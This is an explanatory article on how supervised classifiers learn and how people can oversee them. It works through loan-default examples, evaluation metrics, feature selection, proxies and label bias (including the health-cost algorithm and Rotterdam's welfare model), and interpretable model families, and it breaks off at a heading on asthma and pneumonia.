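# Human oversight of supervised classifiers: feature choice and the interpretability of learned decision functions

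## What does a classifier learn from labelled data?

A supervised classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. A fitting procedure first adjusts it to past cases whose categories are known. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, lenders use them to predict who will default on a loan, and hospitals use them to identify high-risk patients. Human oversight of a classifier means that people review its decisions and can override them, correct the program or stop it. This is hard to do well without some idea of how the program assigns categories, which even its designers often lack because they did not write the steps. They chose the inputs and the intended outputs, and the fitting procedure found a way to get from one to the other.

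The older way was to write the steps by hand. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, give the example of a rule that marks a text as positive if it contains the word "love" without "don't" in front. Whoever wrote that rule can say what it does and why. But such rules break when the data change, and where many properties of a case interact, people find it hard to write good ones at all. So most classifiers now come from supervised learning. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, defines this in its basic form as learning from labelled data, meaning pairs of an input and its correct output, and argues that the same mechanism drives far more of current AI than the definition suggests, large language models included. (For a language model the correct output is just the next word, so the text supplies its own labels.)

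An early example of the method is the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in 1957. It read images of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 photosensors and put each image in one of two classes using a weighted sum of its pixels. Each wrong answer triggered a small correction to the weights. Hardt and Recht (2021) tell this history in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* and think today's practice still looks a lot like the pattern classification of the 1960s.

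### From a loan file to a probability

Suppose a lender has records of a few thousand old loans. Each borrower is a case, and each measured property of a case is a feature. The staff keep two features from each file, the number of payments the borrower missed in the year before applying and the number of years the borrower had lived at the same address. They add a label, the category that the records give for the case, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. A borrower with three missed payments and two years at the address, who later defaulted, becomes the row (3, 2) with the label 1. The fitting procedure uses only these labelled rows and nothing else from the files.

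Next the lender picks a family of decision functions. A decision function turns a case's features into a score, and a family is a set of such functions that share one form. One of the simplest families multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the intercept. Its members differ only in their numbers. Decision trees and neural networks are other families, and the choice among them matters a good deal for what people can later read. Suppose that fitting has picked out this member of the simple family:

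log-odds of default = −1 + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.3 × years at address

The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An applicant with 3 missed payments and 2 years at the address gets −1 + 2.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. To turn that into a probability, the model applies the logistic function:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

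The function σ turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at z = 0, approaches 1 as z increases and approaches 0 as z decreases. Here σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the model's estimate of the applicant's chance of default is 69%. Each further missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.8, or about 2.2, and each further year at the address multiplies them by about 0.74.

This kind of model is a logistic regression. It is small but a fair place to start, because a neural network amounts to many logistic regressions stacked on one another, as Jurafsky and Martin point out.

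### How fitting finds the weights

Nobody at the lender typed in 0.8 or −0.3. To find such numbers, the fitting procedure needs a measure of how bad a given set of weights is, and that measure is the loss. For a logistic regression the usual choice is the log loss. If p is the predicted probability of default and y is the label, then for one case

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

One of the two terms is always zero, because y is either 1 or 0. For the applicant with p = 0.69, the loss is −ln(0.69) = 0.37 if they default and −ln(0.31) = 1.17 if they repay. A perfect prediction has a loss of 0, and a confident mistake has a much larger loss. For example, a prediction of 0.99 for someone who repays has a loss of 4.6.

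Fitting then means finding the member of the family with the lowest average loss over the training cases. Hardt and Recht call this by its standard name, empirical risk minimization, and explain why it does not simply minimize the number of mistakes, which is presumably what the lender cares about. Minimizing that count directly is computationally hard even for weighted sums. A tiny change in a weight also usually doesn't change the count, so the count can't be used to tell which way to move the weight. The log loss replaces the count because it changes smoothly.

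The search itself goes in small steps. The procedure takes a training case, compares the prediction with the label, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss on that case. For the log loss the rule is short:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (p − y) × value of the feature

The learning rate is a small number that the designers set, here 0.1. The intercept follows the same rule with a feature value of 1.

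Start with all weights at 0 and take the borrower (3, 2) who defaulted. The score is 0, so p = 0.5, and p − y = −0.5. The weight for missed payments becomes 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15. The weight for years at the address becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.10, and the intercept becomes 0.05. With these numbers the same borrower scores 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.70, and the predicted probability of default rises from 0.50 to 0.67. (The arithmetic is the same as in an example by Jurafsky and Martin, whose two features count positive and negative words in a film review.)

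After one case, the weight for years at the address has gone up, so the model treats a long stay at one address as a sign of default. The weight rose only because this borrower had a nonzero value for that feature. The update rule uses the error and the feature's value but no information about causes, so a single step raises the weight of every feature present in a defaulter, whether or not it had anything to do with the default. If the lender had also recorded whether each person applied on a public holiday, with 1 for yes, and this borrower had done so, the weight for holidays would also have gone from 0 to 0.05.

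Other cases have to undo the damage. Suppose the next borrower had no missed payments and six years at the address, and repaid:

| | Weight, missed payments | Weight, years at address | Intercept | Predicted default for (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After (3, 2), who defaulted | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| After (0, 6), who repaid | 0.15 | −0.29 | −0.02 | 0.46 |

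The weight for years at the address has changed sign. The weight for missed payments has not moved, because this borrower had a 0 there. The first borrower's prediction is back on the wrong side of 0.5, so the second step partly undid the first. This is normal, and it is why fitting goes through the training cases many times. A useless feature, such as whether the person applied on a holiday, loses its early weight if enough holiday applicants repaid, but keeps some if holiday applicants in these records happened to default more often than the other features would predict.

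In logistic regression, every local minimum of the log loss is also a global minimum, so with sensible step sizes the fitting procedure approaches the same lowest loss from any starting point. A neural network, by contrast, starts from small random weights, and fitting may never reach the best available set. In both cases the fitting procedure, rather than a person, sets the final weights.

### Testing on cases the fitting never used

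A low loss on the training cases is weak evidence that a classifier will predict new cases well. Suppose that only three borrowers in the records applied on a public holiday, and all three defaulted. The loss then keeps falling however large the holiday weight grows, so training will keep raising that weight for as long as it runs. This is overfitting, in which a model closely matches accidents of its training data that do not carry over to new cases. Designers often reduce it with regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. A large weight then lowers the total loss only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty.

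To check whether that has worked, the lender sets aside some of its old loans as a test set before fitting, and afterwards measures how well the finished model predicts them. Usually it also sets aside a development set for comparing versions of the model and choosing settings such as the strength of the penalty. If the designers used the test set for that, they would gradually fit the model to the test set too. Jurafsky and Martin warn that even browsing the test cases for ideas about new features makes the final result look better than it should. With little data, designers can use tenfold cross-validation, in which they split the training cases into ten parts, fit ten models that each leave out a different part, and average the ten error rates on the parts left out.

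Hardt and Recht define the generalization gap as the difference between a model's expected loss in the whole population and its loss on the training cases. The test set provides an estimate of this gap, assuming that the training cases, test cases and future applicants are all drawn independently from the same population.

### Thresholds, kinds of error and AUC

The model outputs a probability, but the lender has to say yes or no, so someone must set a threshold, the score above which a case goes into the category. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from Google's machine learning course, gives the example of a spam filter, which has to put a message with a 75% chance of being spam in one folder or the other.

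A threshold of 0.5 looks natural, but it is right only if both kinds of mistake cost the same. Hardt and Recht derive the best threshold from the costs. If correct decisions cost nothing and the probabilities are accurate, the lender should refuse an applicant when

p ≥ cost of a wrong refusal / (cost of a wrong refusal + cost of a wrong approval)

If refusing someone who would have repaid loses the lender $500 in interest, and lending to someone who defaults loses it $2,000, the threshold for refusal is 500 / 2,500 = 0.2. An applicant with one missed payment and two years at the address has a predicted probability of default of 0.31. Using the same model, the lender grants this person the loan at a threshold of 0.5 and refuses it at 0.2.

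Suppose the lender tries the 0.2 threshold on a test set of 1,000 old loans, of which 100 ended in default. A table that sets the model's decisions against the true labels is a confusion matrix:

| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a default | 60 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model got right, here 870 of 1,000, or 87%. A model that flags nobody would be right 90% of the time. Jurafsky and Martin give a more extreme example, in which a company looks for the 100 posts about its pies among a million, and a classifier that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of them. The lender is still better off with its 87% model, because the 90 wrong refusals and 40 wrong approvals cost it $125,000, while approving everyone would cost it $200,000.

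Two other rates from the table are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of people who repaid that the model flagged, 90 of 900, or 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who repaid, 90 of 150, or 60%. Both rates count the same 90 people but divide by different totals, so a lender can truthfully advertise the 10% even though most of the flags are wrong.

Unlike these figures, the area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. The curve plots the share of defaulters the model flags against its false positive rate as the threshold falls, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter scores higher than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose two defaulters have predicted probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31, and three repayers have 0.57, 0.17 and 0.08. The defaulter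 scores higher in five of the six possible defaulter-repayer pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Hardt and Recht are wary of the AUC, and they plot two classifiers with identical AUCs to show why. At a false positive rate of at most 10%, one classifier catches up to 80% of the positive cases and the other only 50%.

### What a good test score leaves open

If the lender's model does well by every one of these measures, the pattern it found in the old loans also holds in other loans from the same source. This rules out the worst kinds of overfitting but does not show why the pattern holds.

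People have long made good use of unexplained patterns. In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley built a table of how many people were alive at each age in Breslau. He could use it to work out the odds of dying within the year, and from those the fair price of an annuity, without any theory of what people die of. As Hardt and Recht put it, "Prediction requires no physics", and a test on held-out cases measures only how well a classifier predicts "more of the same".

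Very different models can pass the same test. Suppose the lender's records have a third column, the number of reminder letters sent, and every missed payment led to exactly one letter, so the columns for letters and missed payments are identical. A model with a weight of 0.8 on missed payments and 0 on letters gives every borrower the same score as a model with 0 on missed payments and 0.8 on letters. Their losses, confusion matrices and AUCs are equal on the training set and on any test set from the same years. The fitting procedure described above would instead give both columns the same correction at every step and end with a weight of 0.4 on each.

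Suppose the lender now stops sending letters to save postage. An applicant with three missed payments, no letters and two years at the address scores −1 + 1.2 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the predicted chance of default drops from 0.69 to 0.40 even though the applicant's finances haven't changed. No test on the old records could have revealed this problem, because the letters always came in those records. However, a person who looked at the weights and knew how the office worked could have warned the lender.

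Hardt and Recht report that even small natural changes in how data arise can make current models markedly worse. They also hold that any causal conclusion depends on judgments about the problem that data alone cannot verify, so more data of the same kind cannot settle the question of causes. For example, the weight of −0.3 for years at the address might arise because a settled life helps people repay. It might instead arise because older people have lived longer in one place and also earn more, in which case the address has nothing to do with repayment. The lender could add age as a feature and see whether the weight remains, but this tests only rival explanations that somebody has thought of and recorded.

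The designers of the toy model chose its features, its label and its family of functions. They also chose the threshold, which only determines where to cut the model's existing ranking. Training set the weights, so the designers did not choose them or what they respond to in the world. Because the model has only three numbers, anyone can read what it does, even if the reason for the −0.3 remains uncertain. A large neural network has billions of weights, and the people who oversee it have to investigate after training to find out what those weights do.

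## What do designers decide when they choose features and labels?

The lender's staff chose two features and a label before training started. These choices give people their most direct control over a classifier, and people also make some of the worst mistakes when making them.

### How designers choose features

The oldest way to choose features is to ask someone who knows the field. A loan officer might pick income, debts and missed payments, and could explain each choice. Designers can instead start with every column in the database and let a program cut the list down. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) sorts such programs into filter, wrapper and embedded methods.

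A filter scores each feature separately against the label, for example by their correlation, and keeps the top few. This takes little enough computation to work on thousands of columns, but it ignores how features combine. In the lender's records, the columns for missed payments and reminder letters are identical, so a filter gives them the same score and may keep both, though the second adds nothing. It may also discard loan size and income if each predicts little alone, even though their ratio predicts a lot.

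A wrapper fits a model on a subset of the features, measures how well the model predicts, and then tries another subset. A computer can try all 4,095 possible subsets of 12 features, but 315 features have about 7 × 10^94. Designers therefore use shortcuts such as recursive feature elimination, in which the program fits a model on all the features, drops the one that contributed least, and repeats with the rest.

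Embedded methods make the selection part of the fitting itself. The best known is the lasso, a form of regularization with this penalty:

penalty = λ × (|weight 1| + |weight 2| + …)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, which grows by λ for every unit that a weight moves away from zero, however small the weight is. A weight therefore leaves zero only if the move improves the predictions by more than λ per unit. Otherwise it stays at exactly zero and the feature drops out of the model. The penalty is the same whichever column carries the weight, so the lasso gives no reason to prefer payments to letters, and someone who knows the office has to make that choice.

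Designers who use a neural network can skip most of the work of choosing features. They supply raw pixels or words, and training produces the network's intermediate features, called activations, which have no names.

### Should an expert choose, or an algorithm?

Some evidence suggests that experts choose useful features. Kornowicz (2025), in the thesis *Human Integration in AI*, cites an earlier study in which three cardiologists each picked features, and their pooled picks worked better than the full set of available features. Teams in the data science competition described in the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) came to a similar view. One team that attempted all seventeen challenges concluded that features built on domain knowledge consistently beat blind automation, though this is the team's own account rather than a controlled comparison.

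Researchers can now have a language model propose features and vary the domain knowledge it is given. In *LLM-FE* (2025), a language model with domain knowledge built a feature for predicting breast cancer called "proliferation activity", which a doctor would recognize. Without that knowledge, it proposed the plain average of all the features, and the classifier did worse. A result in *KnowFeat* (2026) appears to conflict with this. On a heart disease dataset, the AUC was 0.922 when the language model got only the dataset's metadata and 0.920 when it also got indicators, rules and expert opinions, added step by step.

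The two results are probably compatible, because *LLM-FE*'s comparison removed the domain knowledge, whereas the condition with the least information in *KnowFeat* still included a description of the data. A language model trained on a good deal of medical text may not need an expert's notes once the description identifies which column is blood pressure. *KnowFeat* attributes most of the quality to an automatic check that every proposed set of features had to pass. None of this helps much with facts that are in no textbook, such as when a particular office sends letters.

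Experts also disagree, and the way designers combine their opinions changes the resulting ranking. Kornowicz asked 234 non-specialists to rank features in five domains, including house prices and Covid-19. People who had to agree on a ranking by chat in groups of three ended up 0.32 away from their first rankings, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the largest possible change). People who only saw two other rankings and could then revise their own moved by 0.09.

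Kornowicz and Thommes (2025), in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, tested with 216 participants in the UK whether people who use a classifier care who chose its features. Each participant judged whether patients had cardiovascular disease and whether the home team had won a football match. If the classifier's answer differed from theirs, they saw it and could switch. About half the participants could choose who would select the classifier's features. They picked experts and an algorithm together 48% of the time, experts alone 32% and an algorithm alone 20%. The rest got one of the three at random.

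The classifier used the same six features in every condition, and only the description of how they had been selected changed, so the experiment did not test who selects better features. Kornowicz and Thommes found that people took the advice in 45% of disagreements overall, and that the description had no significant effect on this rate. The results do suggest that people like to hear that experts chose the inputs but ignore this when they decide.

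### Features that people understand

A feature can predict well and still mean nothing to the person who has to check the decision. Rossberg and colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about telling smokers from non-smokers by physical measurements. A program then selected the ten most predictive features, and the researchers kept the five of those that people understood best. For comparison they trained the same kinds of model on the five most predictive features, whether or not people understood them. The table gives balanced accuracy on test cases, which is the average of the accuracies in the two categories. (A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.)

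| | Five most predictive | Five best understood of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Phone customers, decision tree | 74.56% | 73.08% |
| Phone customers, random forest | 75.05% | 75.26% |
| Smokers, decision tree | 76.05% | 75.57% |
| Smokers, random forest | 75.70% | 75.49% |

Swapping features lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points at most, and in one case raised it slightly. For smokers, the swap replaced triglycerides and two liver enzymes with waist size, fasting blood sugar and LDL cholesterol, and kept age and gender.

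This evidence is encouraging but limited. Only 54 usable responses remained after cleaning, about 13 or 14 ratings per feature, and the raters were not the people who would use such a classifier. Some ratings look odd. For example, raters found "Partner" the hardest of the phone company's features to understand, perhaps because nobody had told them how the company records it. The researchers also did not test whether anyone understood the resulting explanations better.

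Misunderstanding matters more when a person makes the final prediction. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) works out when an algorithm should show a feature to someone who may give it the wrong weight. If the right weight is a and the person uses h, then in the simplest case showing the feature lowers the expected squared error by

a² − (a − h)²

For a positive a, this difference is above zero only if h lies between 0 and 2a. Suppose the right weight for missed payments is 0.8. A loan officer who uses 1.5 overreacts but still predicts better with the feature than without it, since 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15. An officer who uses 1.7 would predict better without seeing the missed payments, since 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17. So would an officer whose weight has the wrong sign. By this reasoning, the best features for an algorithm can differ from the best features for a person working with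 it.

### Features from after the outcome

Suppose the lender's database has a column for whether it passed the file to a debt collector. Every selection program described above would rank that column first, because the lender calls a collector only after a borrower has stopped paying. The model would also score very well on the test set, since those old files contain the column too. But no new applicant's file has gone to a collector yet, so the model would treat all new applicants as safe.

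Leakage occurs when a feature carries information that nobody will have when the decision is made. Even ordinary-looking features can leak. The football classifier that Kornowicz and Thommes used, for example, took six match statistics, including shots, passes and possession, and classified whether the home team had won. These features were suitable for the experiment because participants judged finished matches. But none of them would be available before kick-off, so the classifier's balanced accuracy of 64% would not indicate how well it could forecast results.

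Leakage improves a classifier's scores, so it is hard to detect from them. Designers can find it fairly easily by asking who fills in each column and when, but this requires a person who knows how the records are created.

### Why deleting a protected attribute does not remove it

Designers often leave out features such as race or nationality and hope that the classifier's decisions will then not depend on them. A hypothetical example with two groups of 100 past borrowers shows why this fails. The default rate was 40% in group A and 20% in group B. In group A, 90% of people live in district 1, compared with 10% in group B, and everyone else lives in district 2. Within each group, the default rate is the same in both districts.

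| | Group A | Group B | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 90 people, 36 defaults | 10 people, 2 defaults | 38% |
| District 2 | 10 people, 4 defaults | 90 people, 18 defaults | 22% |

A model whose only input is the district gives everyone in district 1 a score of 38% and everyone in district 2 a score of 22%. The average score is then 0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × 22 = 36.4% in group A and 0.1 × 38 + 0.9 × 22 = 23.6% in group B. Although the group is not an input, 12.8 points of the original 20-point gap remain. The district is a proxy, a feature that carries information about a property that the designers left out.

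A threshold widens the gap between the groups. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 30%, it refuses 90% of group A and 10% of group B. Group A is then refused nine times as often, although its members defaulted only twice as often. The lender also refuses the ten members of group B who live in district 1, although only a fifth of them defaulted.

The more separately the groups live, the more of the gap remains. With a split of 70% and 30% instead of 90% and 10%, the same calculation leaves a gap of 3.2 points. But a real lender has many more features than the district, and together they can identify an applicant's group much better than any one of them alone.

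Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models that excluded sensitive attributes on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The comparison included the disparate-impact ratio, which is the rate of favourable decisions in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a ratio of 0.67. A neural network predicted better, with an AUC of 0.792, but had a lower ratio of 0.58. The network may have been better at inferring the missing attribute from the other features, but the overall figures cannot prove that.

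Alcarva then tried reweighing, which gives some training cases more influence than others so that group and label are no longer linked. This raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. Both reweighing and calculating the ratio require knowing which group each applicant belongs to. A lender that deletes the attribute everywhere can therefore no longer check the proxies that remain in its data.

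### When the label is the wrong target

Measures of a classifier's quality compare its output with the label. If the label is a poor stand-in for what people care about, the classifier can score well and still do harm, because the test set uses the same label.

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients for extra-care programs, which offered dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The features came from one year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital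 automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm's cost predictions treated Black and White patients about equally. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But patients with the same score were not equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Spending on Black patients was about $1,801 a year lower than on White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of spending had to underrate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues link the spending gap to barriers such as transport and jobs, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system itself.

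The researchers ran a simulation to see how this affected the program. They took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure comes from a simulation that used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no classifier knows in advance. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) nevertheless presents it as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested a change of label separately, by training three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost,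 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the label alone therefore nearly doubled the share, a smaller increase than in the simulation.

The change also lowered the share of all spending accounted for by patients in the model's top 3%, from 16.5% with the cost model to 12.1% with the model of chronic conditions. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the program exists to save money or to treat the sick, which can't be determined from data.

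The designers had reasons to predict costs. The program was partly meant to reduce them, insurers have good records of them, and the rest of the industry predicted them too. The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the racial bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. After the study, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. Without changes to the features or the training process, the new label reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients at the same score, by 84%.

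Ragnedda and Ruiu argue more convincingly that auditors should ask who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered. An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups would have passed it.

### Rotterdam's 315 features

A classifier used by the Dutch city of Rotterdam had most of these problems. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. In an average year, about 1,000 of those with the highest scores faced an investigation, sometimes with a home visit. The Pulitzer Center reports that Accenture promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in a white paper, and that a city alderman told a broadcaster the algorithm had no bias in its input or output.

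Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, spent two years obtaining what it needed to check. The city handed over the code and the trained model but refused to release the training data. It sent charts of each feature instead, and the reporters found that the file behind the charts accidentally included the actual rows of training data, without the labels.

The model had 315 features. Amsterdam's own welfare classifier used 15, according to Lighthouse Reports. The 315 included age, gender, neighbourhood, children and the length of past relationships. Some were caseworkers' impressions, such as comments on a person's appearance or attitude. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) note in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that another feature described how well the person dealt with pressure and setbacks. Hardly any features had a direct causal link to fraud. Around 20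 concerned language, including a numerical code for the language a person speaks. Many people had the code 0, and the city admitted it did not know what this meant.

Reporters at Lighthouse Reports had the model on their own computers, so they could change one thing at a time. They made two copies of the data, gave everyone in one copy a certain trait and removed it from everyone in the other, and compared how many people scored above the high-risk threshold. They found that people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to score above it as people with good Dutch. When they gave everyone the traits of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone the traits of a single Dutch man.

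In the real data, parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times the expected rate. When the reporters changed only whether a person had children, people with one child were over-represented by a factor of just 1.09. Most of the difference came from other features that go along with having children and so act as proxies for it. Caseworkers also wrote fewer comments about the attitude of people with weak Dutch, and the missing comment slightly raised the score of the reporters' test profile of a migrant worker.

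The label recorded whether an earlier investigation had found a breach, and it counted honest mistakes the same as deliberate fraud. Some of those investigations began with a random draw, but others began with anonymous tips or campaigns against particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. The data also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important feature, and being young raised the score. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random.

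Without the labels, the reporters could not check whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often. They showed what affected the model's scores, but not that the model was wrong about any particular group. The city still accepted their findings of bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions.

The city had already tried to fix the model by deleting features, and changed the selection four times before it gave up. According to Van Schie and colleagues, in 2021 it removed gender and several language features but kept the number of children and the mother's age when she had her first child, which is not a neutral replacement for gender. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register now lists the model as out of use since early 2022. According to its entry, the city also stopped work on a successor because it could not rule out that features such as language skills would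 act as proxies for origin. The same entry states that the algorithm did not process age or health, but the city's own list of features starts with age and also includes days of exemption from job applications on medical grounds.

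## Which decision functions can a person read?

Reporters had Rotterdam's trained model but still had to probe it to find out how it behaved, whereas anyone can read the lender's three numbers in a minute. The difference comes partly from the models' size and partly from the family of decision functions, which the designers choose before training.

People who ask for a readable model can mean several things, and few model families are readable in every sense. A doctor at a bedside may want to compute the output by hand, while a caseworker may only want to see how much each feature added to one person's score. The person responsible for the model may want to correct one part without changing the rest.

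### Linear models and point scores

A person can read the lender's logistic regression because each missed payment adds 0.8 to the score, whatever the other features are. Someone who thinks 0.8 is too harsh can lower it to 0.6 without changing the contribution from years at the address.

Multiplying decimals is inconvenient in an emergency room, so doctors often use point scores, which are linear models with whole-number weights and mostly yes-or-no features. CURB-65, a score for pneumonia patients, gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. *Pneumonia severity scores in resource poor settings* gives all the CURB-65 rules in one line of a table, but describes the main alternative, the Pneumonia Severity Index (PSI), only as a "complex weighted sum" of 20 variables. The paper that introduced the PSI, *A prediction rule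 to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997), used data on 14,199 hospital patients to set the points and tested them on 38,039 others.

Suppose a patient has 65 points from age and medical history. Under the point values in Merck Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)*, a heart rate of 130 adds 10 points and a blood urea nitrogen (BUN) level of 32 adds 20. The total is 95, and admission is recommended from 91 points upward. With a BUN of 29, which adds no points, the patient would score 75 and probably go home. Aujesky and Fine (2008) give 30-day death rates of 8.5% for patients with 91 to 130 points and 2.8% for those with 71 to 90. Someone editing the index could give BUN 10 points instead of 20, but would then have to recalculate these death rates, because some patients would move to a different class.

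A score with twenty variables, such as the Pneumonia Severity Index (PSI), is hard for a person to add up. Kwok, Loke and colleagues (2013), in *Risk Prediction Models for Mortality in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, cite an Australian survey in which most physicians could not accurately approximate PSI scores but did better with the simpler CURB-65. Only 12% of respiratory physicians and 35% of emergency physicians used the PSI always or frequently, although national guidelines recommended it. CURB-65 is only slightly less accurate, with a pooled AUC of 0.79 against 0.82 for the PSI.

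### Trees and rule lists

A decision tree sends each case through a series of questions, such as whether the applicant missed two or more payments, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. A person can follow this by hand even in a fairly large tree, because each case takes only one path. The path explains the decision but doesn't show how much each feature contributed. A person can change the prediction at one leaf without affecting cases that end elsewhere, but changing the question at the top sends cases down different paths throughout the tree.

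A rule list is a tree with a single long branch. The lender might have this one:

1. If the applicant missed three or more payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has lived at the address for at least five years, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant missed any payments, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

Rule 2 covers only people with settled addresses and fewer than three missed payments, although read alone it seems to cover everyone with a settled address. If an editor deletes rule 1, someone with four missed payments and six years at the address falls through to rule 2 and gets the loan. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, points out more generally that each rule's meaning depends on all the earlier ones having failed. Such problems are easy to check for in a list of four rules but not in a list of forty.

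### Generalized additive models

A straight line is a poor fit for many features. The first two years at an address may tell the lender a lot about an applicant, and the difference between year 20 and year 22 almost nothing, yet a weight of −0.3 lowers the score by the same amount in both cases. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

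Here x₁ to xₚ are the features, β₀ is the intercept and E[y] is the expected value of the label, which for a yes-or-no label is the probability of a yes. The function g converts that probability to log-odds. Each f is a curve that turns the value of one feature into a contribution to the score, so a logistic regression is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line.

The formula has no room for features that change each other's effects. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe such a case among pneumonia patients. Without cancer, the risk of death rises with age. With cancer, the risk is highest for the youngest adults, perhaps because their cancers date from childhood. No sum of one curve for age and one for cancer can produce both patterns, so they add terms for pairs of features:

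g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A person can view each two-feature term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the term's contribution. Terms with three features would need a third dimension, which is a good reason to limit terms to two features.

### How boosted trees build a curve

Statisticians introduced GAMs in the 1980s and usually fitted them with smooth curves called splines. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds the curves from many tiny decision trees instead. (Amsterdam's welfare classifier was an EBM.) Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, give the procedure, which for a yes-or-no label goes roughly like this:

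1. Divide the values of each feature into bins with about the same number of cases in each, and start every curve at zero.
2. For every training case, compute the error, which is the label minus the predicted probability.
3. Fit a tiny tree to the errors using only the first feature. The tree cuts the feature's range into a few stretches and finds the average error in each.
4. Multiply these averages by a small learning rate and add them to the feature's curve.
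5. Compute the errors again, do the same for the next feature, and return to the first feature after the last one.

Suppose half of all borrowers defaulted, so the model starts by giving everyone a default probability of 0.5. Among borrowers with three or more missed payments, 80% defaulted, so their average error is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first tree raises this part of the curve by 0.003. Over hundreds of rounds, these steps build up the curve's shape, and they get smaller as the errors shrink.

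Ordinary boosting also adds up small trees, but each tree can use several features, chosen to reduce the error most. An EBM allows only one feature per tree. A thousand trees that use only missed payments add up to a function of missed payments alone, so the program can merge them into a single lookup table and discard the trees. Training on the features in turn also prevents any one feature from being credited with all the information that several share. *InterpretML* (2019), the paper that introduced the EBM software, says the learning rate is so low that the order of the features makes no difference.

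To choose pairs of features, the program first builds the best model it can from single features. It then ranks all pairs by how well they explain the remaining errors and keeps the top few, using cross-validation to decide how many. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains that the final curves are averages over several models, each fitted to a different subsample of the data. Where the models' curves differ, the software can draw wide error bars.

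The result meets two of the three demands well. The contributions are exact because they are the numbers that the model adds up. Editing is fairly easy because the software shifts each curve so that its average over the training cases is zero, so an editor can remove a curve without changing the average score. Computing a prediction by hand is possible but tedious, as it takes one lookup per term.

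### Asthma and pneumonia

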